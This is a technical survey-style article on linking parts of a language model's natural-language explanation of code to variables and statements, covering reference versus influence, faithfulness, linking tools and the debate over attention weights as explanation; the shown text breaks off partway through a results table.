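# Linking parts of a natural-language explanation to variables and statements in code

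## Code, explanations and what a link between them can mean

Language models can judge code and explain their judgement in prose. Linking the explanation to the code means matching each phrase to particular variables, expressions or statements, so that a person can see which part of the program the phrase is about, or which part led the model to its answer. The subject belongs to explainable AI, the study of why models produce their outputs, and uses methods from software engineering for dividing a program into parts.

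A short Python function serves as the example throughout:

```python
def read_item(items, index):
    limit = len(items)
    if index > limit:
        return None
    return items[index]
```

The function's callers pass only non-negative indices, so Python's rule that negative indices count from the end of a list does not apply. A model receives the function and is asked whether it is defective. The model's answer, or *verdict*, is "defective", and its explanation is "The check compares index with limit using >, so when index equals limit the final line reads past the end of items."

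The explanation is true. A list of three items has the indices 0, 1 and 2, while `limit` is 3. A call with index 3 gets past the check, because 3 is not greater than 3, and `items[3]` then raises an error. Replacing `>` with `>=` fixes the function. Anyone who knows Python can also match "limit" in the explanation to the variable `limit`, and "the final line" to `return items[index]`. But reading the explanation and the code cannot show whether that variable or that line influenced the model's answer.

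### Tokens and program entities

A language model does not work on variables and statements. It works on tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed vocabulary, and it produces text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is then a product, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, derive from the chain rule:

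P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) · P(t₂ | t₁) · … · P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

When the model is about to write the first "limit" in its explanation, its context contains the code, the question, the verdict and the words "The check compares index with". Any of these can raise the probability of "limit". When it writes the second "limit" a few words later, it could be copying the word from its own sentence without using the code.

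The order of verdict and explanation matters too. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, writes x for the input, ŷ for the answer and z for the explanation. A system that predicts first draws ŷ from p(ŷ | x) and then z from p(z | x, ŷ), while one that explains first draws z from p(z | x) and then ŷ from p(ŷ | x, z). In the `read_item` example the verdict comes first, so no word of the explanation can have contributed to it. If the explanation had come first, its phrases could have helped cause the verdict, as can any reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

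Tokens often don't match the grammatical units of a program, because the tokenizer, which cuts up the text, merges characters that often occur together in its training data and ignores grammar. *TokDrift* (Li, Deng and Nie, 2025) gives the example of the name `sortedLst`, which Llama 3's tokenizer cuts into `sorted`, `L` and `st`. In other cases, an opening bracket and the name after it become one token, such as `(String`. Compilers and interpreters instead divide code by fixed rules. Their first stage, lexing, always divides `x+1` into a name, an operator and a number, whatever the spacing. A parser then arranges the pieces into an *abstract syntax tree*. In the tree for `read_item`, the comparison `index > limit` is one node beneath the `if` statement, with `index`, `>` and `limit` beneath it.

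The syntax tree supplies sensible end points for a link, here called *program entities*. These are named or delimited parts of a program, such as a variable, an expression or a statement, and are usually several tokens long. *Evaluating and Explaining Large Language Models for Code Using Syntactic Structures* (Palacio, Velasco and colleagues, 2023) maps tokens to entities by parsing the code and using the character positions that every node of the tree carries. All tokens between a node's start and end belong to that node. In the paper's example, the name `string` covers the tokens `str` and `ing`, and the parameter list around it covers those two along with the brackets, the comma and the second parameter.

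A method must then combine the tokens' numbers into one for each program entity. Palacio and colleagues do this with the model's confidence in each token. The five parts of their parameter list have the values 0.07, 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.1, so the whole list gets 0.23 by the mean and 0.1 by the median. *Protocode* (2025), a method for explaining generated code that relies on the same alignment, takes the mean. The same choice arises for any *attribution score*, a number that a method gives to a program entity for its contribution to a chosen output. A sum favours long statements, while a mean can hide the score of one decisive character, such as the `>` in `read_item`, by averaging it with its neighbours. A token like `(String` also spans two entities, so there is no correct way to assign its score.

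A model's output can depend on features of code that are not program entities, such as spacing and naming style. Li and colleagues changed only these two features, which don't affect a program's behaviour. The best performer among their nine models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, still changed its prediction in 6.09% of the cases where the tokens changed. Their tasks were bug fixing, summarising and translation, so the rate for verdicts about defects may differ. But an account that divides all the influence among variables and statements leaves out any effect of spacing.

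Variables add another complication because they can occur more than once. In `read_item`, `index` occurs three times: as a parameter, in the comparison and inside the square brackets of the last line. The words "when index equals limit" refer to the comparison, so linking them to the parameter would identify the right variable but the wrong occurrence. A link therefore has to specify whether it points to all occurrences of a variable or to one of them.

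### Three claims that one link can make

A line from the word "limit" in the explanation to the variable `limit` in the code could stand for any of three claims.

*Reference* is the relation between a phrase and the program entity it names or describes. It depends only on the prose and the program, so it holds whether or not a person wrote the sentence.

*Influence on the wording* is how much the entity changed the probability that the model would write the phrase. One measures it by comparing P(phrase | code, verdict, earlier words) with the same probability for a program in which the entity is absent or different. The verdict must be the same in both cases, because otherwise any edit that changed it to "correct" would count as an influence on every word of the explanation.

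*Influence on the verdict* is how much the entity changed the probability of the answer. Measuring it means comparing P("defective" | code) with P("defective" | altered code). Neither probability involves the phrase in the explanation, which is relevant only because people usually want to know whether the code an explanation cites is the code that changed the verdict.

Each claim can hold without the other two. Suppose an experimenter replaces the last line of `read_item` with `return None`, so that the function no longer reads from the list, but the model still answers "defective" and writes "the final line reads past the end of items" with the same probabilities as before. Then "the final line" in the original explanation refers to `return items[index]`, but that statement influenced neither the wording nor the verdict. Perhaps the model writes this sentence whenever a `>` appears near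 a length.

Renaming the function from `read_item` to `fetch_item` might change the model's explanation from "reads past the end" to "fetches an element past the end" without changing its verdict. The name would then have influenced the wording, even though "reads" describes what the last line does and does not refer to the name.

The model may have learned from its training data that functions which return `None` on bad input often have bug reports. If so, changing `return None` to `raise IndexError` makes the verdict "defective" less likely. But the explanation never mentions `return None`, and given the verdict "defective", the change doesn't affect the probability of the explanation's wording.

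In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a model answers questions with the help of documents and cites them, but a cited document may not have influenced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) describes a model that already knows the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model did not get the answer from the document. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one citation in seven was unfaithful in this way on questions based on Wikipedia, and that training agents with rewards for correct answers did not lower the rate. These citations link to whole passages, and the rate for links to lines of code could be quite different.

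Whether an explanation is true is separate from all three claims. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show a C function with an out-of-bounds read at a call to `strncpy`. Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but it blamed a call to `sprintf` and described the use of `strncpy` as good practice. The word "sprintf" refers unambiguously to the `sprintf` call, but the diagnosis is wrong. Across ten models, from GPT-3.5 to Grok-4, Lu and colleagues put the share of correct verdicts with flawed reasoning at 30.3%. They had GPT-5 compare each model's stated cause with one verified by experts, so the figure counts false explanations. It is still unknown what led the models to those verdicts, and for the C function it may even have been the `strncpy` call.

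An explanation can describe code correctly without showing which code the verdict it explains depended on. In *Structured Security Explanations for Learning-Based Vulnerability Detection* (2026), one reviewer rated 205 of 210 explanations by GPT-5.4 as fully correct, and the other rated 209. The sample covered only 30 functions, but even a perfect score on a large sample would show only that the model describes code accurately.

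### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. Both terms also apply to links between an explanation and code. A link from the word "limit" to the variable `limit` is plausible to any programmer, but as a claim about influence it is faithful only to the extent that it matches what determined the model's output.

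Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human ratings can measure only plausibility, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They argue that an explanation's usefulness does not show that it matches the model's reasoning either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the sensible-looking highlights accompany the right answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

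Language models are good at writing plausible explanations. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) conclude in their survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that free-text explanations are more plausible than other kinds but lack guarantees of faithfulness. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes this imbalance partly to how developers train the models.

Measuring faithfulness is hard because nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and compare it with the explanation. Sun describes the existing tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, with conclusions that vary across tasks and models, and regards their validation as an open problem. Jacovi and Goldberg had earlier rejected a yes-or-no standard because an explanation simplifies and so will deviate from the model somewhere. They preferred to ask how faithful an explanation is for a given model, task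 or kind of input. Influence on the wording and influence on the verdict are narrower notions than faithfulness, which is an advantage because each is a difference between probabilities that an experimenter can estimate.

### Who needs which claim

A developer reading a vulnerability report mostly needs the explanation to identify the relevant code and to be true. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (Johnson, Fomina and colleagues, 2025) describes a code editor plugin that passes warnings from a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it, to GPT-4o. The model then writes an explanation that refers to the variables and lines concerned. The tool decides what to flag, so the model has no verdict of its own to trace. Four security trainers rated 90% of the explanations good or very good for accuracy. But Johnson and colleagues noticed that the explanations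 implied a vulnerability even when the warning was a false alarm, and precise references to the code then only make the mistake more convincing.

In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, Hu, Ahir and colleagues (2026) describe a C function that uses memory after freeing it. The model's verdict was right, but its explanation placed the freeing too early, at a call to `cache_remove`, which only removes a key from an index. An outdated comment beside the call contained the same false claim. Hu and colleagues believe the comment caused the error. If so, it influenced the wording of a sentence that refers to the call. Deleting the comment and asking the model again would test this. Their auditing tool has the model fill in a structured record of its reasoning and checks, among other things, whether the variables named there exist in the code. This check on reference needs no access to the model's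 probabilities or internals.

A researcher auditing a model wants a link to show which parts of the code influenced the verdict, for instance to find out whether the model detects flaws or responds to suggestive names. When Johnson and colleagues renamed the variables, methods and classes in a set of Java test programs, GPT-4o's F1 score, which combines missed flaws and false alarms into one number with a maximum of 1, fell from 0.74 to 0.69, while o3-mini's stayed at 0.86. The names evidently changed some of GPT-4o's verdicts, but a score computed over many programs cannot show which name mattered in which program.

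Finding that out requires a method that scores or tests individual program entities. *Attention* weights are numbers inside the model that set how much it draws on each earlier token when processing the current one, and researchers have treated them as ready-made scores for links. *Ablation* removes or masks part of the input and measures how the output changes. A *counterfactual edit* replaces part of the program with different but still natural code, such as `>=` in place of `>`, to see what the model answers for the edited program.

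## Which code element a phrase refers to

What a phrase refers to depends only on the prose and the program, so two programmers can check it by each marking the code element they think the phrase means and comparing their answers. Some evidence on how well readers agree comes from comments programmers wrote about their own code.

### Linking comments to Java code

Panthaplackel, Gligoric and colleagues (2019), in *Associating Natural Language Comment and Source Code Entities*, turned the question into a classification task. They take a noun phrase from the comment on a Java method and decide, for every token of the method, whether it is associated with the phrase. These are the tokens of Java's own lexer, so a whole name counts as one, and the task leaves out keywords, operators and brackets. The comments are `@return` comments, the part of Java's standard documentation format that describes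 what a method returns. Panthaplackel and colleagues chose them because they are more structured than free text. One comment in their data promises "the opcode of the current bytecode" for this method:

```java
public int next() {
    final int opcode = currentBC();
    setBCI(_nextBCI);
    return opcode;
}
```

The phrase "the current bytecode" is associated with `currentBC`, `opcode` and the `int` before `opcode`, but not with `setBCI`, `_nextBCI` or the other `int`, which is the method's return type.

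Labelling such links by hand is slow, so the training labels come from version histories. When a commit adds a noun phrase to a comment and also changes the method, the code tokens it adds are labelled as associated with the phrase, and existing tokens are labelled as not associated. The positive labels are noisy because a commit can include unrelated edits. The negative labels are more reliable because the phrase is unlikely to refer to code older than itself. About 1,000 popular GitHub projects yielded 16,305 cases, of which 970 remained after filtering: 776 for training, 77 for validation and 117 for testing. The filters removed very short methods and 828 cases that simple name matching could solve completely, so the remaining cases are harder than average.

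One of the researchers then corrected the labels of the 117 test examples by hand. A token kept its "associated" label if it met one of four criteria:

- the phrase refers to it directly;
- it is an attribute, type or method of the thing the phrase refers to;
- the code sets it equal to that thing;
- changing it would make it necessary to update the phrase.

Only the first criterion covers reference in the narrow sense. The second explains why one `int` in the example counts and the other doesn't. The fourth depends on whether the comment would remain true after an edit, so it can include code that the phrase never mentions. Together, the criteria are broad. In the training data, which was labelled automatically, the median phrase has two words, and the median method has 25 candidate tokens and 10 associated ones. A stricter rule would give different answers that could be checked just as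 well, so which code a phrase refers to depends on the rule used. The annotators had to work through a sample together before they settled on theirs.

To test the labels, a graduate student from outside the team independently judged 286 tokens from 25 of the test examples. The two sets of judgements had a Cohen's kappa of 0.713. Kappa corrects the observed rate of agreement, p_o, for the rate p_e that chance alone would produce:

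κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

The agreement score of 0.713 is good, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, but it leaves real disputes. All 286 tokens already had the automatic label "associated", and the two programmers who annotated them only decided which of these labels to reject. The score therefore shows that they mostly agree about proposed links. Nobody reviewed the tokens without this label, so it is unknown whether the two would have found the same links in an unmarked method.

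Panthaplackel and colleagues trained two models. The first, a neural network, classifies each token separately, using features such as shared words, learned representations of the phrase and the token, and the token's place in the syntax tree. It reached an F1 of 0.677. The second, a conditional random field, labels the whole sequence jointly, on the theory that the label of an `int` depends on the name beside it. It reached 0.618, perhaps because it had too little data for its extra parameters. Both models were trained with 867 additional examples from deleted phrases, whose labels are even noisier. Without these examples, the scores were 0.610 and 0.559.

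Matching words in the phrase to names in the code scored 0.428 and found only a third of the associated tokens. Names often don't show the connection. In one example, "problems" refers to a variable `e`, which a reader can tell only by knowing that `e` holds an exception and that exceptions signal problems. Over a third of the links that the trained classifier proposed were wrong. For one phrase containing "value", it chose `Math` and `0`, possibly because "value" often occurs near arithmetic.

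### Asking a language model for the links

More recent tools use a language model instead of training a classifier. They give the model the code and the explanation, and ask it to split the explanation into segments and name the code that belongs to each.

*NaturalEdit* (Tang, Meininger and colleagues, 2026) links summary phrases to code in an editor extension that lets developers change a program through its summary. The extension numbers the lines of code and sends them with the summary to GPT-4.1. It prompts the model to copy up to ten phrases exactly from the summary and to give, for each phrase, one or more code fragments with their line numbers. The line numbers distinguish identical fragments, such as the three occurrences of `index` in `read_item`.

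Line numbers go out of date as soon as someone edits the file, so NaturalEdit converts each link into an anchor in the syntax tree. The anchor records the path from the root of the file to the smallest node containing the code, plus that node's type, name and a hash of its contents. After an edit, the extension scores candidate nodes by multiplying how well the path matches by how well the node itself matches. Links survive an added blank line, and the extension can usually find code that has been moved or renamed, although Tang and colleagues haven't yet measured how robust this is. The language model alone determines which code each link points to, so the anchors preserve wrong links as well as correct ones.

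Two computer science researchers rated 487 of these links for accuracy and for coverage, meaning whether a phrase was linked to all the relevant code. They gave identical ratings 94.3% of the time. Tang and colleagues report 48 average scores for the links, the summaries and their revisions, and 42 of these lay between 4.5 and 5 on a five-point scale. Such high scores make the agreement less meaningful, because raters who give nearly everything a 5 will agree however carefully they look. The most detailed summaries in paragraph form scored lower, at 4.08, for the size of their segments, because neighbouring phrases often pointed to almost the same code.

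In a study, 20 developers completed 95.0% of their tasks correctly with NaturalEdit and 81.7% with a reduced version. The reduced version lacked the links, but also the adjustable summaries and the feature that turns instructions into summary edits, so the difference can't be attributed to the links alone. Inspecting a link was the developers' most common logged action, with 488 occurrences. Tang and colleagues warn that a readable summary can increase people's sense of control while hiding inaccurate links.

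*IVIE* (Yan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) describes an editor extension that links explanations to code as it generates them. A language model divides newly generated code into expressions or blocks and writes a short explanation for each, which appears beside it. Yan and colleagues judged 97 of 100 generated explanations correct, meaning complete, true and matched to the exact boundaries of the expression. All 100 concerned just two calls to an image-processing library, so the figure can't be extended to long functions. In a study, 32 programmers understood generated code better with Ivie than with a chatbot in the editor. The method doesn't help with an explanation that already exists, such as a model's justification of a verdict.

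In *Natural Language Outlines for Code* (Shi, Altınbüken et al., 2025), a model outlines a function by dividing it into consecutive sections and writing a statement about each. It can either repeat the code with the statements inserted as comments or return only the statements and their line numbers. The first method occasionally altered the code. The second was four to five times faster, but weaker models can put statements in the wrong place. Developers rated outlines for 30 Python functions they had contributed, and with the best combination of model and method, they found 80% of the outlines completely correct. This rating covers the whole outline and doesn't distinguish a false statement from a true one in the wrong place.

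The accuracy of the links is least certain in work on teaching. In *Counting the Trees in the Forest*, Smith, Fowler and colleagues (2025) use GPT-4o to divide students' explanations of short functions into segments and match each segment to the lines it describes. An explanation with many segments probably goes through the code line by line, while one with a single segment probably states the overall purpose. Treating any answer with more than one segment as line-by-line at first agreed with human graders on only 68% of answers, because GPT-4o kept splitting off the description of the function's first line, contrary to the examples in its prompt. Discarding those segments raised agreement to 81%, with a kappa of 0.61. But the number of segments can be right even when every segment is matched to the wrong line, and Smith and colleagues want a formal analysis of the segments before students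 see the links.

In most of these evaluations, as in the Java study, people judged links or texts that a system had produced. People accept a reasonable-looking link more easily than they notice that a better one is missing. A stricter test would have several programmers draw links on unmarked code, then compare the model's links with theirs.

### Tracing names to catch invented code

When a phrase should refer to a code element but doesn't, that is a sign of error. *ETF* (Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues, 2024) uses this to detect hallucinations in summaries of Java methods, meaning claims that the code contradicts or doesn't support. A parser lists the names in the method, and a language model lists the code entities mentioned in the summary. The second task takes some understanding because words like "list" and "while" can be either code or English. String matching then pairs the two lists.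 If a name in the summary has no match in the code, the sentences that contain it count as ungrounded. For each name that has a match, a language model checks whether the sentences that mention it describe it correctly. One wrong description marks the whole summary as hallucinated.

The test data consist of 411 summaries by seven language models, divided into 9,933 samples that each pair a name with its sentences. Eight annotators with Java experience found 303 incorrect descriptions in 130 of the summaries, nearly a third. Two groups of annotators independently judged 4,354 of the samples and reached a kappa of 0.72. The Java comment study reported almost the same kappa, but its annotators judged which code a comment is about, while these annotators judged whether a description is true.

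With GPT-4o, tracing the names gave an F1 of 0.73 for whole summaries, compared with 0.28 when the same model read the code and the summary and looked for errors. For individual names, the F1 was 0.61. This score averages the F1 for correct and incorrect descriptions, and since only about 3% of the relevant descriptions are wrong, a program that called every description correct would score about 0.49. The method is therefore fairly good at detecting that a summary contains an error but much worse at locating it.

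The share of names that matched nothing in the code ranged from 8.7% for Llama3-70B to 19.6% for Granite-20B. Some were invented, such as a "Hub" API that a model had apparently inferred from the exception name `HubException`. Others were harmless. For example, one summary restated a method in longer code, and the check flagged the new names although the restatement may well have been accurate. The search for code entities can also miss a reference, as when a summary writes "prepared statement" for the class `PreparedStatement`, and the summary's claims about that class then go unchecked.

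### Phrases without a simple target

Names are the easy case. Explanations of defects often describe what several lines do together, or complain about code that isn't there.

The verb in "reads past the end" describes `items[index]`, and a programmer asked what the phrase refers to would probably mark that expression. Whether the read goes *past the end* depends on two other lines, the comparison and the assignment that makes `limit` the length of the list. Changing `>` to `>=` would make the phrase false, so the operator would belong to the link under the fourth criterion of Panthaplackel and colleagues. Their task couldn't record this, because it excludes operators, and their data leave out commits that add verb phrases.

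Both the narrow link and the wide one are defensible, but not every format can represent the wide one. An outline assigns each of its statements a single continuous section of code. NaturalEdit allows several separate fragments, though under its rating guide a missing variable declaration is a minor omission. But in `read_item`, the line `limit = len(items)` is half of the reason the comparison is wrong. It seems best to store the expression that the phrase describes separately from the statements that make the description true. People will probably agree more readily about the expression, and program analysis can often find the statements by tracing where the values of `index` and `limit` come from.

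The phrase "never checks that items is not None" clearly refers to the parameter `items`, but the check has no matching code because the complaint is that it doesn't exist. The complaint is still true, since passing `None` instead of a list makes the function fail at `len(items)`. No single line proves that the check is missing, so a programmer has to read the whole function to confirm it.

Automatic linking handles phrases about missing code poorly. String matching would find `None` in `return None`, which is unrelated to the complaint. NaturalEdit's prompt requires at least one code fragment for every phrase the model extracts, so the model can skip the phrase but can't record that its target is missing. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that Ivie can't show explanations that stand apart from the code, such as those about optional arguments that a function call leaves out. A useful link could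 point to where the check should go, just before `len(items)`, and label the target as absent. That location is a suggested repair, though, and another programmer might reasonably put the check in the function's callers.

A false claim that a check *exists* can look very similar. Maharaj and colleagues give the example of a short method, `getString`, that fetches a value from a database result. Granite-20B's summary says that the method first checks whether the `ResultSet` object is null and throws an `SQLException` if it is, but the method contains no such check. Comparing names is unlikely to expose the error, because `SQLException` appears in the method's first line and `ResultSet` differs from the variable `resultSet` only by a capital letter. Flagging every phrase without a target would catch the error, but it would also flag the correct complaint about `read_item`. A tool therefore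 has to consider whether the phrase is used to assert or deny that the code exists.

Finally, suppose the explanation had said that the check compares `index` with `max_index`. A parser can confirm that `read_item` has no variable of that name. The model that wrote the explanation may have used the wrong name for `limit`, in which case the reader can correct the sentence, or it may be describing a variable that functions of this kind often have. A language model told to find the best-matching code might well return `limit` in either case, which would hide the mistake. Checking names against the parser's list before asking for links avoids this. However, the list must cover everything the function can use, because a name missing from an excerpt may be defined elsewhere in the program or in a library. Almost all the annotators in Maharaj and colleagues' study found descriptions of such outside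 functions ambiguous.

### Correct reference without influence

Even if a link passes all these checks, it is not evidence that the linked code influenced the wording or the verdict. In NaturalEdit, the request that creates the links contains the code and the finished summary but nothing from the computation that produced the summary, so the request would be identical if a developer had typed the same summary by hand.

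In real summaries too, code probably influences phrases that don't refer to any part of it. In the data of Maharaj and colleagues, the Java method `getJobID` takes a job name and only returns −1, but Granite-20B's summary explained how the method connects to a database and retrieves the job's ID. The words about the database refer to nothing in the code. Maharaj and colleagues attribute them to the method's name. They are probably right, but they inferred this from reading the code and the summary and did not test it by renaming the method.

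## Scoring links with attention weights

To find out whether a name such as `getJobID` influenced a summary, one can look at the model's attention weights, which are the easiest part of its computation to obtain. A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, calculates them for every token it writes. Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about how much these weights explain.

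### How a model computes attention

At each position in its context, a transformer keeps a vector, which is a list of numbers. Its layers update these vectors one after another, and attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention *heads* that work in parallel. From the vector at position i, a head derives three shorter vectors: a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. The weight that position j places on position i is

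αⱼᵢ = exp(qⱼ·kᵢ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qⱼ·kₘ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and m runs over all positions that j can draw on. In a model that writes from left to right, these are j itself and everything before it. A better match between query and key gives a larger weight, and the division makes the weights from j add up to 1. The head then outputs a weighted sum of the values:

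zⱼ = Σᵢ αⱼᵢ vᵢ

The model predicts each token from the position before it. In an explanation of `read_item` that includes "The check compares index with limit", the attention weights from "with" help the model choose "limit". The weights from "limit" help it choose the next word, so a tool that uses them to link "limit" to the code is off by one token.

### One score for a phrase and a program entity

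Suppose the phrase is "using >" and the program entity is the comparison `index > limit`, with one token for each word or symbol. The following weights from a single head are invented. While the model writes "using", the head places 0.02, 0.06 and 0.02 on the three tokens of the comparison. While it writes ">", the weights are 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05. Adding them up gives 0.10 for "using" and 0.30 for ">", and the average over the phrase is 0.20. For a phrase P and an entity E, the score from one head is

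A(P, E) = (1/|P|) Σⱼ Σᵢ αⱼᵢ

where j runs over the tokens of the phrase, i runs over the tokens of the entity, and αⱼᵢ now means the weight on i while the model writes j.

This version sums the attention weights over the entity's tokens. Averaging them instead can reverse a ranking. For example, if a statement has ten tokens with a weight of 0.03 each and another entity has one token with a weight of 0.10, the statement ranks higher by sum (0.30 to 0.10) but lower by mean (0.03 to 0.10). The sum is easier to interpret because it is the share of the head's attention that went to the entity. However, a sum can never rank the `>` in `read_item` above the `if` statement that contains it.

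The weights also cover the question, the verdict and the words already written, so the code may receive only a small share. If the whole function gets 0.05 and one statement in it gets 0.03, a tool that rescales the code's weights to add up to 1 will show 60% for that statement. Rescaling preserves the ranking of the entities but hides from the user that 95% of the attention went elsewhere.

The remaining step is to combine the scores from all heads and layers. CodeBERT, a small, early model of code, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, which gives 144 scores for every pair of phrase and entity. The simplest method is to average them. If one head scores 0.20 and the others score zero, the average is about 0.0014. Taking the maximum instead would preserve that head's score, but it would also pick up high scores from heads that do something unrelated, such as attending to the preceding token.

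*TokenScope* (Esmaeili and Fard, 2026) describes an open-source tool that groups attention by syntax. The tool records attention weights while a model generates Python code, then uses a parser to assign each token to a node in the syntax tree. If a token overlaps several entities, the tool assigns it to the one with the highest preset priority. Names rank above delimiters, so a token that joins a bracket to a name counts towards the name. Users can view the results by token, expression, statement, line or block, and a heatmap shows the attention between code entities.

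TokenScope also calculates an "attention mass" for each generated token, which is meant to be the average weight that later tokens place on it. With N generated tokens, the formula for token i in one head is

AM(i) = (1/(N − 1)) Σⱼ αⱼᵢ, for j from i + 1 to N

The divisor is the same for every token, but tokens near the end have few successors, so they get low scores whatever their role. To link an explanation to code, one would count only the weights from the explanation's tokens. Esmaeili and Fard say that attention alone is an incomplete proxy for a model's decisions, and they don't test whether high-scoring entities influenced the output.

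### What has to hold for attention to show influence

Concluding that `limit` influenced a word because the model attended strongly to `limit` requires several assumptions.

Scoring links with attention weights can fail because a large weight doesn't always mean a large contribution. A head multiplies each weight by a value vector, and some of these vectors are much longer than others. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a head places a weight of 0.7 on the colon at the end of the `if` line and 0.2 on the `>`. If the vector from the colon has length 0.1 and the vector from the `>` has length 1.5, the colon contributes 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 and the `>` contributes 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.30, but a map of the weights would highlight the colon.

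Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore proposed measuring ‖αf(x)‖, the length of the vector that the head passes on, where f(x) is the token's vector after the head has transformed it. Saad and Sharma (2023), in *Naturalness of Attention*, applied this measure to CodeBERT with 5,000 Java and 5,000 Python snippets. The markers at the start and end of the input had higher average weights than any kind of code token, but by this measure they contributed less than names. Saad and Sharma suggest that CodeBERT attends to these markers when no other token is useful, because its weights must still add up to 1.

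To check how well each measure matches the syntax tree, they also counted how many of the token pairs with a high value share a parent in the tree. In the best head of layer 2, the share was 83.4% for vector lengths and 54.8% for weights. In the last layer, the figures were 48.1% and 37.4%, while in layers 3 and 7 the weights did slightly better. The study showed that weights and contributions can differ in a model of code, but for linking explanations it is now mainly of historical interest. CodeBERT reads code and doesn't write explanations, and two tokens can share a parent without either having influenced an output. Vector length also ignores direction, so it misses cases where two long vectors cancel each other out, and later layers may not use what a head passes on.

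Scoring links with attention weights also assumes that the information at a position is about the token at that position. This is true at the input to the first layer, but afterwards every position holds a mixture of information from different tokens. After a few layers, the position of the colon in `if index > limit:` may contain information about the whole comparison, and the position of the second `limit` may record that the variable holds the length of the list. A late head that attends to the colon could then be retrieving the comparison, in which case even a correct measure of the colon's contribution would produce a link to the wrong program entity.

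Finally, different weights should lead to a different output, because otherwise it is hard to see how these particular weights explain it. In CodeBERT, the value vectors and each head's output at a position have 64 numbers. If the input has 200 tokens, there are 200 weights, and infinitely many choices of weights give the same output. Naim and Asher (2024) show in *On explaining with attention matrices* that such alternatives exist whenever the number of tokens exceeds the length of the value vectors by more than one, which for CodeBERT means more than 65 tokens.

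Naim and Asher nevertheless defend attention as an explanation. They split the weights a at one position into two parts, a = a⊥ + a♯, where a♯ sums to 0 and has no effect on the head's output. They call the remaining part, a⊥, *efficient attention*, and it is the same for all weights that give the same output. In their experiments, replacing one set of efficient weights with another changed the predictions.

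They also argue, incorrectly, that efficient weights are never negative and so can still be read as shares. Take three tokens whose transformed vectors are the single numbers 10, 0 and −10, with weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01. The efficient weights are roughly 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. The output is still 9.7, but the middle token now has a third of the total weight although it contributes nothing. Making the weights unique therefore doesn't make them a measure of each token's influence.

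### The dispute over attention as explanation

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested the assumptions experimentally. Most of their models were recurrent networks, which were common before transformers and process a text word by word, producing a vector for each word. A single attention layer weighted these vectors, and the weighted sum determined the answer. The tasks included classifying film reviews, recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries and answering questions about news articles.

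The first experiment ranked the words of each text by attention and compared this ranking with two others. One was based on gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's representation. The other was based on how much the output changed when each word was removed. The measure of agreement was Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. On film reviews, τ averaged about 0.44 for gradients and 0.34 for removal. On newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball, the averages for gradients were only 0.07 and 0.21, depending on the predicted class.

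Jain and Wallace acknowledge that gradients and removal have their own weaknesses, so attention may not be the cause of the mismatch. But gradients and removal agreed with each other better than either agreed with attention. Jain and Wallace also replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word in isolation. The new model classified about as well, and on the newsgroup posts τ for gradients rose to 0.79 and 0.75. So attention matched the importance of words fairly well when each position contained information about only one word. This supports the objection about mixing, which is likely to be more serious in a transformer with dozens of layers.

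In their second experiment, Jain and Wallace changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the trained model, including its word vectors, fixed. In one version they shuffled the weights at random 100 times per text. In another they searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that would still produce almost the same output. For one negative film review, the model had placed much of its attention on "waste". They found weights that emphasised "was" instead, and the output was 0.01 in both cases, where 0 means negative. Shuffling the weights for this review changed the output by a median of 0.006. The output did not depend on the original attention weights, although a heatmap highlighting "waste" would have looked convincing.

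Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first experiment and disputed the second. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace inserted new weights by hand, separately for every text, so they hadn't shown that any model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention can provide *an* explanation without providing the only one, so finding other weights that give the same result doesn't prove that the actual weights played no part.

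They ran four tests on the classification tasks, again with recurrent networks. First, they forced the model to attend equally to every word. The F1 on news articles barely fell, from 0.964 to 0.960, while on the diabetes data it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They argue that when a model doesn't need attention, its attention weights can't explain much and manipulating them proves little, so they dropped both news datasets. Second, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values, to see how much the weights vary without manipulation. The weights varied little for short film reviews but a lot for patients without diabetes, which makes the manipulated weights for those patients less remarkable.

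In the third test, they trained a simple network that processes each word in isolation and gave it fixed attention weights from various sources. In the fourth, they trained a complete model, the "adversary", to give the same answers as the original with weights as different as possible. They also used the adversary's weights in the simple network, with these F1 scores:

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
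|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
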